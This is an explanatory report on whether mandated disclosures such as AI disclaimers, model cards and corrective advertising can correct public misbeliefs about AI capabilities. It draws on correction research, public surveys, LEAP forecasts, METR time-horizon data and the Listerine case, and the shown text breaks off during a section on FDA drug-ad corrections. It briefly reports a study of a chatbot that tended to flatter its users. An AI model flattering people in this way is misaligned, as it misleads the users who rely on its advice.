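# Can mandated disclosures correct public misbeliefs about AI capabilities and risks?

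## What would it take for a required notice to correct a false belief?

Mandated disclosure is information that a law, regulator or court requires a company to give to buyers or the public. Examples include cigarette warnings, ingredient lists and loan terms, and lawmakers have begun to apply the same tool to artificial intelligence (AI). Usually the hope is that people who know more will choose better. Sometimes the aim is narrower, to correct a false belief that many people hold about a product.

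Legal scholars disagree about whether mandated disclosure works at all. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, gives the usual legal definition, which is a rule that one party to a transaction must give the other information. Whalen also describes the criticism of such rules by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". An article in The Regulatory Review argued in reply that some disclosure rules have succeeded, and that the failures probably don't justify giving up on the rest. Much of the criticism concerns long documents, such as the 15,000 words of terms that an iTunes customer once had to accept before buying a song. A notice that contradicts one false claim in a single sentence might work better.

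Four forms of disclosure matter here. Corrective advertising is what a company must run to undo a false belief that its earlier advertising helped create. The standard example is the American order that made Listerine's manufacturer admit that the mouthwash did not prevent colds. A warning label is a short required statement or picture about a hazard, on or beside the product. A disclaimer is a standing notice that limits what a user should assume, such as "AI can make mistakes" under a chat box. The fourth form is a document that a company must publish, which for AI is often a model card or system card reporting a model's uses, test results, limits and risks. Most people probably learn what such a document says, if at all, through intermediaries (journalists, evaluators, regulators and professionals) who read it and pass its content on.

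### From the notice to the belief

Researchers have long treated warnings as messages that can fail at several points. In Wogalter's (2002) model, a message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver, then must pass through stages of attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it changes behaviour. To correct a belief, a notice must reach a person, who must then notice, understand, believe, remember and apply it.

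People drop out at each of these steps. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants who saw a disclaimer in a banner above AI-generated information rated its influence on them at 3.11, compared with 3.12 among those who saw no disclaimer, which suggests that many had learned to ignore the banner. One respondent who read the disclaimer trusted the system more because it seemed aware of its limits. People also forget corrections. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (Song, Chae and Groeling, 2026) describes two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants in which the effects of successful fact-checks often wore off, though short reminders made them last longer.

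Even when people believe a message, they may not act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Labels that mentioned the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. A label saying only that the system was AI had no measurable effect even on trust.

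The losses multiply. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that 45% of the public hold a false belief. A notice reaches 40% of them. Half of those notice it, 80% of those who notice it understand it, half of those who understand it believe it, and 60% of those who believe it still remember it when somebody asks. Then

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.048

so the notice corrects 4.8% of the people who were wrong, and the misbelief falls from 45% to about 43%. Of every 1,000 people, 450 started out wrong and about 428 still are. If only half of those who remember the correction also act on it, the share whose behaviour changes is 2.4%.

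The invented figures are not especially pessimistic, yet most opinion polls would miss a change this small. To have a good chance of detecting a fall of two percentage points, a researcher would need to survey roughly 8,000 people before the notice and another 8,000 after it. The arithmetic also explains why laboratory results look so much better than field results. An experimenter who puts the notice on a screen, makes people read it and tests them a minute later pushes reach, noticing and memory close to 100%, so the same notice corrects 40% of mistaken participants, more than eight times the share in the field example.

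This crude example assumes that each person sees the notice at most once, that nobody hears the correction second-hand from a newspaper or a doctor, and that the notice misleads nobody who was already right. A long campaign could do much better than 4.8%.

### Remembering the correction, using the false claim

People can also accept a correction and still reason from the false claim, which the multiplication leaves out. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) describes the classic demonstration, in which 61 students read 13 short reports about a warehouse fire. The fifth report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near a short circuit. For one group, the eleventh report said that the closet had been empty. After a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions that required inference,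 such as what might have caused the explosions.

Students who never saw the correction relied on the paint and gas 3.88 times on average, compared with 3.40 times for those who saw it. A comparison group, which had read about the same goods only as stock in a shop across the street, did so 1.13 times. The correction had therefore removed about a sixth of the excess, although 80% of the students who received it could recall it. Only 13% of all the students named the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, so anyone who surveyed them with just that question would have concluded that the false story had almost disappeared.

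In a second experiment, the correction worked better when it also supplied another cause, petrol-soaked rags that pointed to arson. Inferences from the paint and gas fell to 2.60, compared with 4.14 after a bare denial and 2.10 among students who had read only about the arson. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) describes two possible explanations for why people keep relying on a corrected claim. They may want a complete account of an event and prefer a discredited cause to none, or the claim and its correction may both stay in memory, with the familiar claim coming to mind more easily. *I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) replicated the basic effect with the fire story in French, though with only 44 participants.

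Meta-analyses differ on how well corrections work. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation had only a small remaining influence after correction (a correlation of −0.05). Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original falsehood, which is mildly encouraging for corrective advertising. But a 2023 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were on average unsuccessful. In its revised version, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

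Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average combined how far corrections moved people's beliefs with how far the false beliefs persisted, counting the second as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost, counted as negative, gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight. When the two measures are separated, the same data show corrections moving beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations and false beliefs persisting by 0.39.

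In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracin defended the pooling, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. They put the correction effect at 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.50. At that size, about 65% of uncorrected people believe the false claim more strongly than the average corrected person does. Their reply also gives reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller, since studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the literature. Simmons warns against relying on any of these averages because the underlying studies differ so much. Still, it is fairly clear that corrections partly reduce false beliefs among people who read them.

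Specific warnings work better than vague ones. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people relied less on a retracted claim when they were told beforehand, in detail, that retracted information can continue to influence them. A general reminder that facts are not always checked before release was less effective. A standing disclaimer on a chatbot looks much more like the general reminder.

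For some years, researchers feared that corrections would strengthen the beliefs they targeted. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this effect in 2005 among American conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Processing political misinformation* recounts that they failed to replicate the result in 2006, and the paper's own two experiments found no backfire either. A related worry was that repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth more familiar and therefore more believable. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration of this was an unpublished study of a flyer about flu vaccine. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) failed to reproduce a later published case in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*.

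Corrections rarely backfire, so fear of backfire is a poor reason to withhold one. A possible exception is a correction that readers distrust. Prike and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,156 people and found no backfire immediately or after a week, but the evidence became mixed when they chose stories in which readers would distrust the correction. Readers may well distrust a correction that a company was ordered to publish.

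### Which beliefs have a right answer

A notice can correct a false belief only if the truth is known. Some misbeliefs conflict with settled facts, such as the belief that a mouthwash prevents colds or that a human types a chatbot's replies. A notice can contradict these in one sentence, and the fire experiment and the studies that followed it are a fair guide to how people will respond.

Other misbeliefs are bad estimates of something measurable. If a chatbot answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly and a user supposes that it answers 95%, the user is off by 15 points, and the remedy is to state the correct figure. The notice also needs to say which questions and which model were tested, and when. Unlike regulators of mouthwash, regulators of AI face the problem that a new model can make the figure obsolete within months.

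Other beliefs are forecasts that informed people dispute and no measurement can yet settle, such as whether AI will put most people out of work or threaten human survival. A notice can still report facts about the dispute, such as the conclusions of a developer's own risk assessment or how researchers' opinions divide. Someone who reads these facts and keeps a minority view does not hold a misbelief, so a study that counts movement towards the majority forecast as "correction" is measuring persuasion.

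### Lower trust and better judgement

Estimates of reliability need two separate measures, because a person can be right about a system on average and hopeless at spotting its errors. Calibration is the match between how reliable people think a system is and how reliable it is. Discernment is how much more they trust its correct answers than its wrong ones. In their simplest form:

Calibration gap = average trust − share of answers that are correct

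Discernment = average trust in correct answers − average trust in wrong answers

The table uses invented figures for a hypothetical system that is right 80% of the time. Trust runs from 0 to 100, and a positive gap means overtrust.

| | Trust in correct answers | Trust in wrong answers | Average trust | Calibration gap | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90 | 80 | 88 | +8 | 10 |
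| Mild general warning | 82 | 72 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Strong general warning | 60 | 50 | 58 | −22 | 10 |
| Signal that flags doubtful answers | 90 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 50 |

The mild warning closes the calibration gap completely, but its readers are no better at telling a good answer from a bad one. The strong warning leaves its readers too suspicious of a fairly good system. Both produce blanket scepticism, lowering trust equally in correct and wrong answers. If a survey measured only average trust, the mild warning would look the same as the signal that flags doubtful answers.

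Researchers use finer versions of both measures. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by how confident people were in them, then averaged the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size, so that overconfidence in one group could not cancel underconfidence in another. For discernment, they used the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer attracts more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People reading the explanations of three language models scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. These figures describe models that are now old, but the gap shows that useful information existed and was not reaching users. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without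 improving their discernment. Both measures improved when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence.

A notice with the same wording beside every answer cannot show which answers are wrong. Nor could a company simply flag all the errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model that used its own confidence to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

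Blanket scepticism also turns up outside AI. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, including a control group. In the United States and Poland, most of these interventions lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects were not statistically significant in Hong Kong, and in the United States, the only place with a follow-up survey, they had disappeared within a week. Study design may explain some of this scepticism. The American Psychological Association notes in its consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, that scepticism can rise when a test contains more false items than true ones.

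General warnings can sometimes improve judgement, though. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a warning about possible inaccuracies helped 419 participants detect fabricated AI answers without significantly lowering their belief in genuine ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a persistent disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow a model's advice on questions from the American law school admission test, but not on the study's other task. Warnings probably work by prompting people to check an answer, which helps when they have the knowledge or time to do so, but people who ask a chatbot about a drug interaction often have neither.

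## What do people get wrong about AI?

Many people misunderstand how chatbots produce answers. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. The sample was weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed the data and found that 45% thought the AI was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background was writing each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Blind guessing among the four options would have produced 25%.

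Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to help. Among regular users, 27% answered correctly and 44% chose the database. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots are for writing and answering questions in text, but only 39% knew that chatbots learn to write by reading huge amounts of text. A third thought that programmers had written down rules for writing.

The wording probably makes the public look somewhat less informed than it is. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so someone who has seen one list its sources has a reason to pick the database. Some respondents may also have avoided "guessing" because it is an unflattering word for a process that usually gives sensible answers. A question about "hallucinations" has a similar weakness because it partly tests vocabulary. A person can know from experience that chatbots invent things without knowing the word for it. In the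 sample, 51% knew that the term refers to AI making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it.

Mishra argues that people who imagine AI takes its answers from a database of verified facts will trust those answers too much. That's plausible, but the survey didn't test it, and people could just as easily imagine a database full of errors.

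For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots came first at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI or language models at 6%. Only 3% named search engines. These answers show that people have quite different systems in mind when they see "AI" in a poll or warning label, though none of the answers is a misbelief, since robots can run on AI. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. About half still did not use chatbots, so many people's beliefs about AI come from something other than using it.

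### Accepting wrong answers

Believing that an AI system looks up its answers in a database matters less than accepting a false answer from it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's answer in place of their own reasoning. They used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

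One group worked alone, and the other could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Participants did not know that the researchers had programmed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or a wrong answer that sounded confident (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (Orland, 2026) reports that the chatbot was wrong about half the time and that, in one of the studies, people consulted it on about half the problems.

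Orland reports that across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The "80%" figure that also circulates seems to come from a smaller group of 359 participants who, according to AI Productivity, followed the chatbot's advice 79.8% of the time when it was wrong and 92.7% of the time when it was right. The 12.9-point difference is a behavioural measure of discernment, and it is small for puzzles that anyone can check with a pencil. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people who adopted the chatbot's answers were also more confident in them.

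It is less clear that these participants overestimated AI. They had no reason to suspect that the chatbot was rigged, and an ordinary chatbot would have solved most of these puzzles. Trusting a source that is nearly always right is sensible, so the experiment mainly shows that people rarely check the chatbot's answers. Shaw told PsyPost that these were controlled experiments with structured puzzles and not "a complete map of AI use in the wild", and that using AI is often rational.

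Calibration studies, such as the one by Steyvers and colleagues, are better evidence that people overestimate AI, but their results date quickly. If models improve, the same level of confidence that was too high last year can be accurate or even too low this year.

### Expecting slower progress than experts do

People who trust individual AI answers too readily may still underestimate what the best systems can do now or will soon be able to do. The largest source of evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has asked computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for numerical forecasts about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts. The institute puts the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent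 record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the US public. The public group is mostly especially engaged participants from earlier research. It is weighted to match the population but may still be better informed than the country as a whole.

In *Introducing LEAP*, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and more in 21%. There was no statistically clear difference in the other 9% (the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding). The table shows some of the larger gaps. FrontierMath is a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student several days.

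| Median forecast, made in 2025 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips by autonomous vehicles in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |

Expert and public predictions overlapped a lot, even though their medians differed. A randomly chosen expert was only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

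Some of these figures differ in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual review. The highlights of one chapter give the expert forecast for AI-assisted work in 2030 as 80%, which is almost certainly a mistake, because the chapter text gives 18%, as Murphy and colleagues do. The text also gives 18% for 2027, where the LEAP summary quoted in *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives 8%. It also reports that the public expects slower progress than experts in 71% of the cases where the two groups diverge, but 71% is the share of all cases. The share of diverging cases is about 77% (71 out of 92). The error about the 71% is harmless, but anyone who repeats the 80% figure will make the public's forecast look 70 points too low instead of 8.

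Even the correct figure of 18% might have been higher if the forecasters had seen a higher baseline. When they answered, they saw a baseline of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of an economics paper. That estimate was later revised to a range whose midpoint is 4.1%.

### The eight-hour milestone

One LEAP question allows an unusually direct comparison with events. It concerns the "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first estimates how long skilled people take to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form:

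P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts success four times in five. Setting P to 0.8 gives

T₈₀ = T₅₀ / 4^(1/b)

so the 80% horizon is always shorter, often by a large factor. If b is 2/3, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of only two. Neither figure says how long a model can work without supervision, or how long it takes to finish.

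In the eighth round of LEAP, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, forecasters estimated when a model would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2037 for the public, 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

All three groups also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours at the time, and the median forecasts were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median less than three weeks after the public made its forecasts.

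METR's more recent headline figures use the 50% measure, so they are not directly comparable with the eight-hour forecast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

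There are two rough ways to estimate the current 80% horizon. The first starts from 3.1 hours in May. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 doublings at 3.6 months each, or five months, until October 2026. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, which supports this method. The second uses the gap between them. In the spring of 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, eight times as long. Dividing a 50% horizon of 27 hours by eight gives an 80% horizon of about 3.4 hours, which at the same pace would reach eight hours in the spring of 2027.

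Both calculations are estimates, and progress could slow. But it would have to slow drastically for the experts' median of 2030 to be right, let alone the public's median of 2037. On this question, the experts' median looks about three years too late and the public's about a decade too late.

The milestone would be hard to interpret. METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, a computer can check whether they were completed successfully, and the human testers know far less about them than people doing similar work in their own jobs. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

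A tenfold increase in AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete measured by how long they take people, also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a reason to be careful with simple extrapolations, although Fithian's curve is close to a straight line above half an hour, where current models are.

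The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is a larger problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared METR-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about research work inside the companies. For the same models, the METR-based estimate of how long a task a model can complete with 80% success was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks from its work. In METR's own November tests, its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

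In late 2026, the belief that AI cannot do a day's professional work unaided is false for many well-defined programming tasks but true for much other work. Researchers who score this belief as an underestimate in a survey have to specify which tasks they mean.

### Experts are not the answer key

Most of the gaps between the public and the experts in LEAP can't be counted as public errors, because nobody yet knows the answers. The experts also disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and 49% to the uncertainty that individual experts expressed. On AI-discovered drugs, the top quarter of experts expected at least half of new drug sales in 2040 to come from them, and the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. The public's median of 15% falls between those two figures. Leaders of AI companies, who are also experts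 in some sense, expect much faster progress than the panel does.

Experts change their minds as well. Between the first and eighth rounds, the same experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. A correction that brought the public into line with the superforecasters' 2025 view would have needed updating nine months later.

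Experts can even misjudge how well their own forecasts are doing. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a best 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66). Yet METR's figure of 27 hours in November is only slightly above Cotra's original median, allowing for the change of tasks. Forecasters also did reasonably well in 2025, at least on benchmarks related to AI research, where Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes their median forecast as mostly "on the money". Expert forecasts are probably the best available guide to where AI is going, but a regulator can't use them to identify which members of the public hold a false belief.

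One of LEAP's most quoted findings also had a wording problem. Its first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would, among other things, outperform any human software engineer. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. As titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out, that is a different question. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expects 10% of the panel to report it even if it doesn't. The best answer to LEAP's question is then

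0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

although the expert's actual probability is 20%. With other assumptions the gap could be much larger. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it, so nobody can be sure which question the respondents were answering. Another critic objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and this may have pushed answers upwards.

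The institute corrected the report's wording. It defended the format, saying that researchers can later score a forecast of the panel's vote, but not a vague judgement about whether progress was rapid. It also argued that its main findings rest on many questions, and titotal agreed that one flawed question out of 18 does not overturn them. This criticism does not undermine the comparison between the public and the experts, but the 23% figure is poor evidence of what experts believe.

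Surveys about whether AI will be good or bad are even worse measures of misbeliefs. The AI Index reports a 2024 Pew survey in which 73% of AI experts and 23% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. In the same research, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. The public therefore seems to expect slower adoption of AI than experts do, but more damage to employment. These two expectations are compatible, and neither has yet proved false.

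The belief that chatbots are conscious is contested. The AI Index reports that users frequently perceive chatbots as entities with needs. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a machine of this kind could have it. People who think a chatbot has feelings may be wrong, as may people who are certain it doesn't, so a pollster has no clear basis for counting either view as a misbelief.

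### Errors in both directions

The public both overestimates and underestimates AI, at least on questions that have answers. Many people accept a chatbot's wrong answers without checking them, and many think AI is far from milestones that it has already reached or is months from reaching. A message that only lowers people's estimates of AI, or only raises them, will mislead some recipients.

A warning that makes people less willing to follow any of a chatbot's answers can also lead them to reject correct ones. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, users followed 92.7% of a chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. At those rates, users of a chatbot that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly would accept about 88 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A warning that halved their willingness to follow any answer would save them from 2 wrong answers and lead them to reject 44 more right ones.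 They would work out some of those 44 for themselves, and the warning might still be worthwhile where an error could be fatal. It would also look much better if the chatbot were wrong half the time, as the one in the experiment was.

A message about how quickly AI is advancing carries the opposite risk. It might correct someone who expects the eight-hour milestone in 2037, but also persuade them that they don't need to check a chatbot's advice about their medication. If someone makes both errors, a notice that simply raises or lowers their trust in AI would correct one and make the other worse. None of the surveys described here measured both errors in the same people, so we don't know how many people make both. Later sections examine experiments that tried both kinds of message.

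## Did ordering Listerine and other advertisers to correct themselves work?

The first corrective advertising order that a company fought in court was for Listerine mouthwash. Its makers had promoted it for colds and sore throats since it went on sale in 1879, and had advertised it directly to consumers since 1921. In 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, filed a complaint against the manufacturer, Warner-Lambert. In 1975 it ruled that the claims were false. *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Quimbee's summary of the case, cites survey evidence that 70% of the public thought Listerine worked on colds and sore throats.

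In *Warner-Lambert Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, Wright (1977) explained for the appeals court that viruses cause colds, Listerine kills bacteria, and gargling cannot carry enough Listerine to the places where the viruses enter the body. The company relied on a four-year study in which schoolchildren who gargled with Listerine had fewer colds. But the comparison group had no placebo for the first two years, and for the last two it gargled with coloured water that did not smell or taste like Listerine.

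The FTC ordered Warner-Lambert to put this sentence in every Listerine advertisement: "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity." In print, the type had to be at least as large as the main text. On television, an announcer had to speak the words while they appeared on the screen, with no music or other sound. The requirement lasted until the company had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, its average yearly budget from 1962 to 1972, so advertising less would only have delayed the correction.

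The FTC had also wanted the sentence to begin with "Contrary to prior advertising", but the court struck those words out. Wright reasoned that the phrase could only attract attention or humiliate the company. The rules on type and sound already attracted attention, and humiliation would have been excessive when the company might have made its claims in good faith. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1978, as Time's *Corrective ads for Listerine* reported, and the corrections began. In their 1984 review of the FTC's programme, Wilkie, McNeill and Mazis called corrective advertising one of the most controversial regulatory proposals of recent years.

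### What the Listerine campaign changed

The campaign ran for about 18 months. *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages* describes two surveys of the campaign's effects on the public. One, by Armstrong, Gurol and Russ, found a 21% reduction in "salient beliefs", a score that multiplies how strongly people believe a claim by how much it would matter to them when buying mouthwash. The other, by Michael Mazis, found that false beliefs had fallen by 11% and their importance to buyers by 6%.

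These results are closer than they look. If belief falls by 11% and importance by 6%, their product falls by roughly 16%, which is not far from 21%.

Based on the surveys, around six in ten Americans probably still thought that Listerine helped with colds after its manufacturer had told them for a year and a half that it did not. That assumes 70% believed it beforehand. The figure is about 62% if the 11% is a proportional fall and 59% if it means percentage points. This estimate is shaky, because the 70% comes from evidence gathered years earlier and the 11% may describe how strongly people believed the claim, not how many did.

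That result is disappointing for such a favourable case. The correction was short and plainly worded, and it contradicted one claim about one product. It also came from the company that had made the claim, which research on corrections suggests should help. Still, the United States had roughly 160 million adults at the time, so a fall of eight percentage points would mean that more than 12 million people gave up a false belief. The correction also ran in advertising that the company would mostly have bought anyway. A regulator could call this a success only if the goal was to reduce the misbelief rather than end it.

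Belief might have fallen a little even without the corrections, because newspapers and magazines covered the case and Warner-Lambert had to stop making its claims about colds. A before-and-after survey alone cannot separate these effects from the effect of the corrections.

Viewers also seem to have treated the corrected commercials as ordinary commercials. Burke Marketing Research studied the campaign for the FTC, which summarised the results in 1981. According to the summary, quoted in Gurol and Sotnick's *Does Corrective Advertising Affect the True Claims?*, viewers understood that each commercial's main purpose was to promote the product, and adding the correction had not significantly changed how well the sales message came across. This was good news for Warner-Lambert but more awkward for the FTC, because viewers who took in the sales message as usual may have paid little attention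 to the correction in the middle of the commercial.

Repetition probably matters a great deal. In a longitudinal experiment published in 1978, Robert Dyer and Philip Kuehl found that limited exposure to a Listerine correction did not fully correct people's beliefs. The real campaign exposed people to the correction many more times, but it also had to counter more than half a century of advertising.

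### Why corrections do better in the laboratory

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the real Listerine correction, copied from national television, in a laboratory. Participants first watched an old Listerine advertisement with the false claims about colds and answered questions about them. They then saw one of three corrections, mixed with advertisements for other products, and answered the questions again. One was the real correction, which the company had made by splicing the required sentence into an existing commercial about bad breath. The researchers made the other two, with an actor who spoke for either the company or the FTC. The scores combine belief in the three false claims with their importance to the viewer.

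| Correction | Score after the deceptive advertisement | Score after the correction | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Listerine commercial | 8.1 | 3.1 | 62% |
| Specially made, company speaking | 5.3 | 1.4 | 73% |
| Specially made, FTC speaking | 8.2 | 2.4 | 71% |

A similar score fell by only 21% in the national survey, even though Listerine repeated its correction for 18 months. The same commercial produced a drop about three times as large in the laboratory.

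Forced exposure explains much of the gap, since people at home had seen the bad-breath commercial many times and had no reason to notice one new sentence in it. Armstrong and colleagues add that personal experience may have seemed to confirm the cold claims. Colds go away by themselves, so people who gargled would have recovered anyway.

The laboratory participants had watched the deceptive advertisement shortly before they first answered the questions, so some of the belief that the correction removed may have been only minutes old. People who had heard the claim since childhood presumably held it more firmly. All three groups saw a correction, so the comparison also cannot show how far scores would have dropped if people had answered the same questions twice without a correction.

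The court struck out the words "Contrary to prior advertising" from the correction. In the experiment, the real correction, which lacked the phrase, worked about as well as the specially made version in which the FTC spoke, which included it. But the phrase was meant to make people notice the correction, and everyone in the laboratory was already watching. Whether it would have helped people watching at home is still unknown.

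Laboratory studies are still useful for comparing wordings or speakers, and for testing whether people understand and believe a message once they have seen it. A correction that fails in the laboratory will almost certainly fail on television. If it succeeds, the effect measured is roughly the most that a single exposure could achieve outside the laboratory.

Other researchers were dissatisfied with this kind of evidence, so they ran a national field study of the correction that the FTC obtained for STP, an oil additive. They complained that earlier researchers had mostly forced students to watch messages in a laboratory, and had usually chosen the messages and measures without regard to what regulators wanted to know.

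### Corrections of drug advertisements

Later experiments used much larger samples. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates prescription drug advertising, can ask companies to correct misleading commercials. According to the FDA's *Completed Research Projects*, Bayer aired such a correction in 2009 for Yaz, a birth control pill, after the agency warned it about misleading claims.

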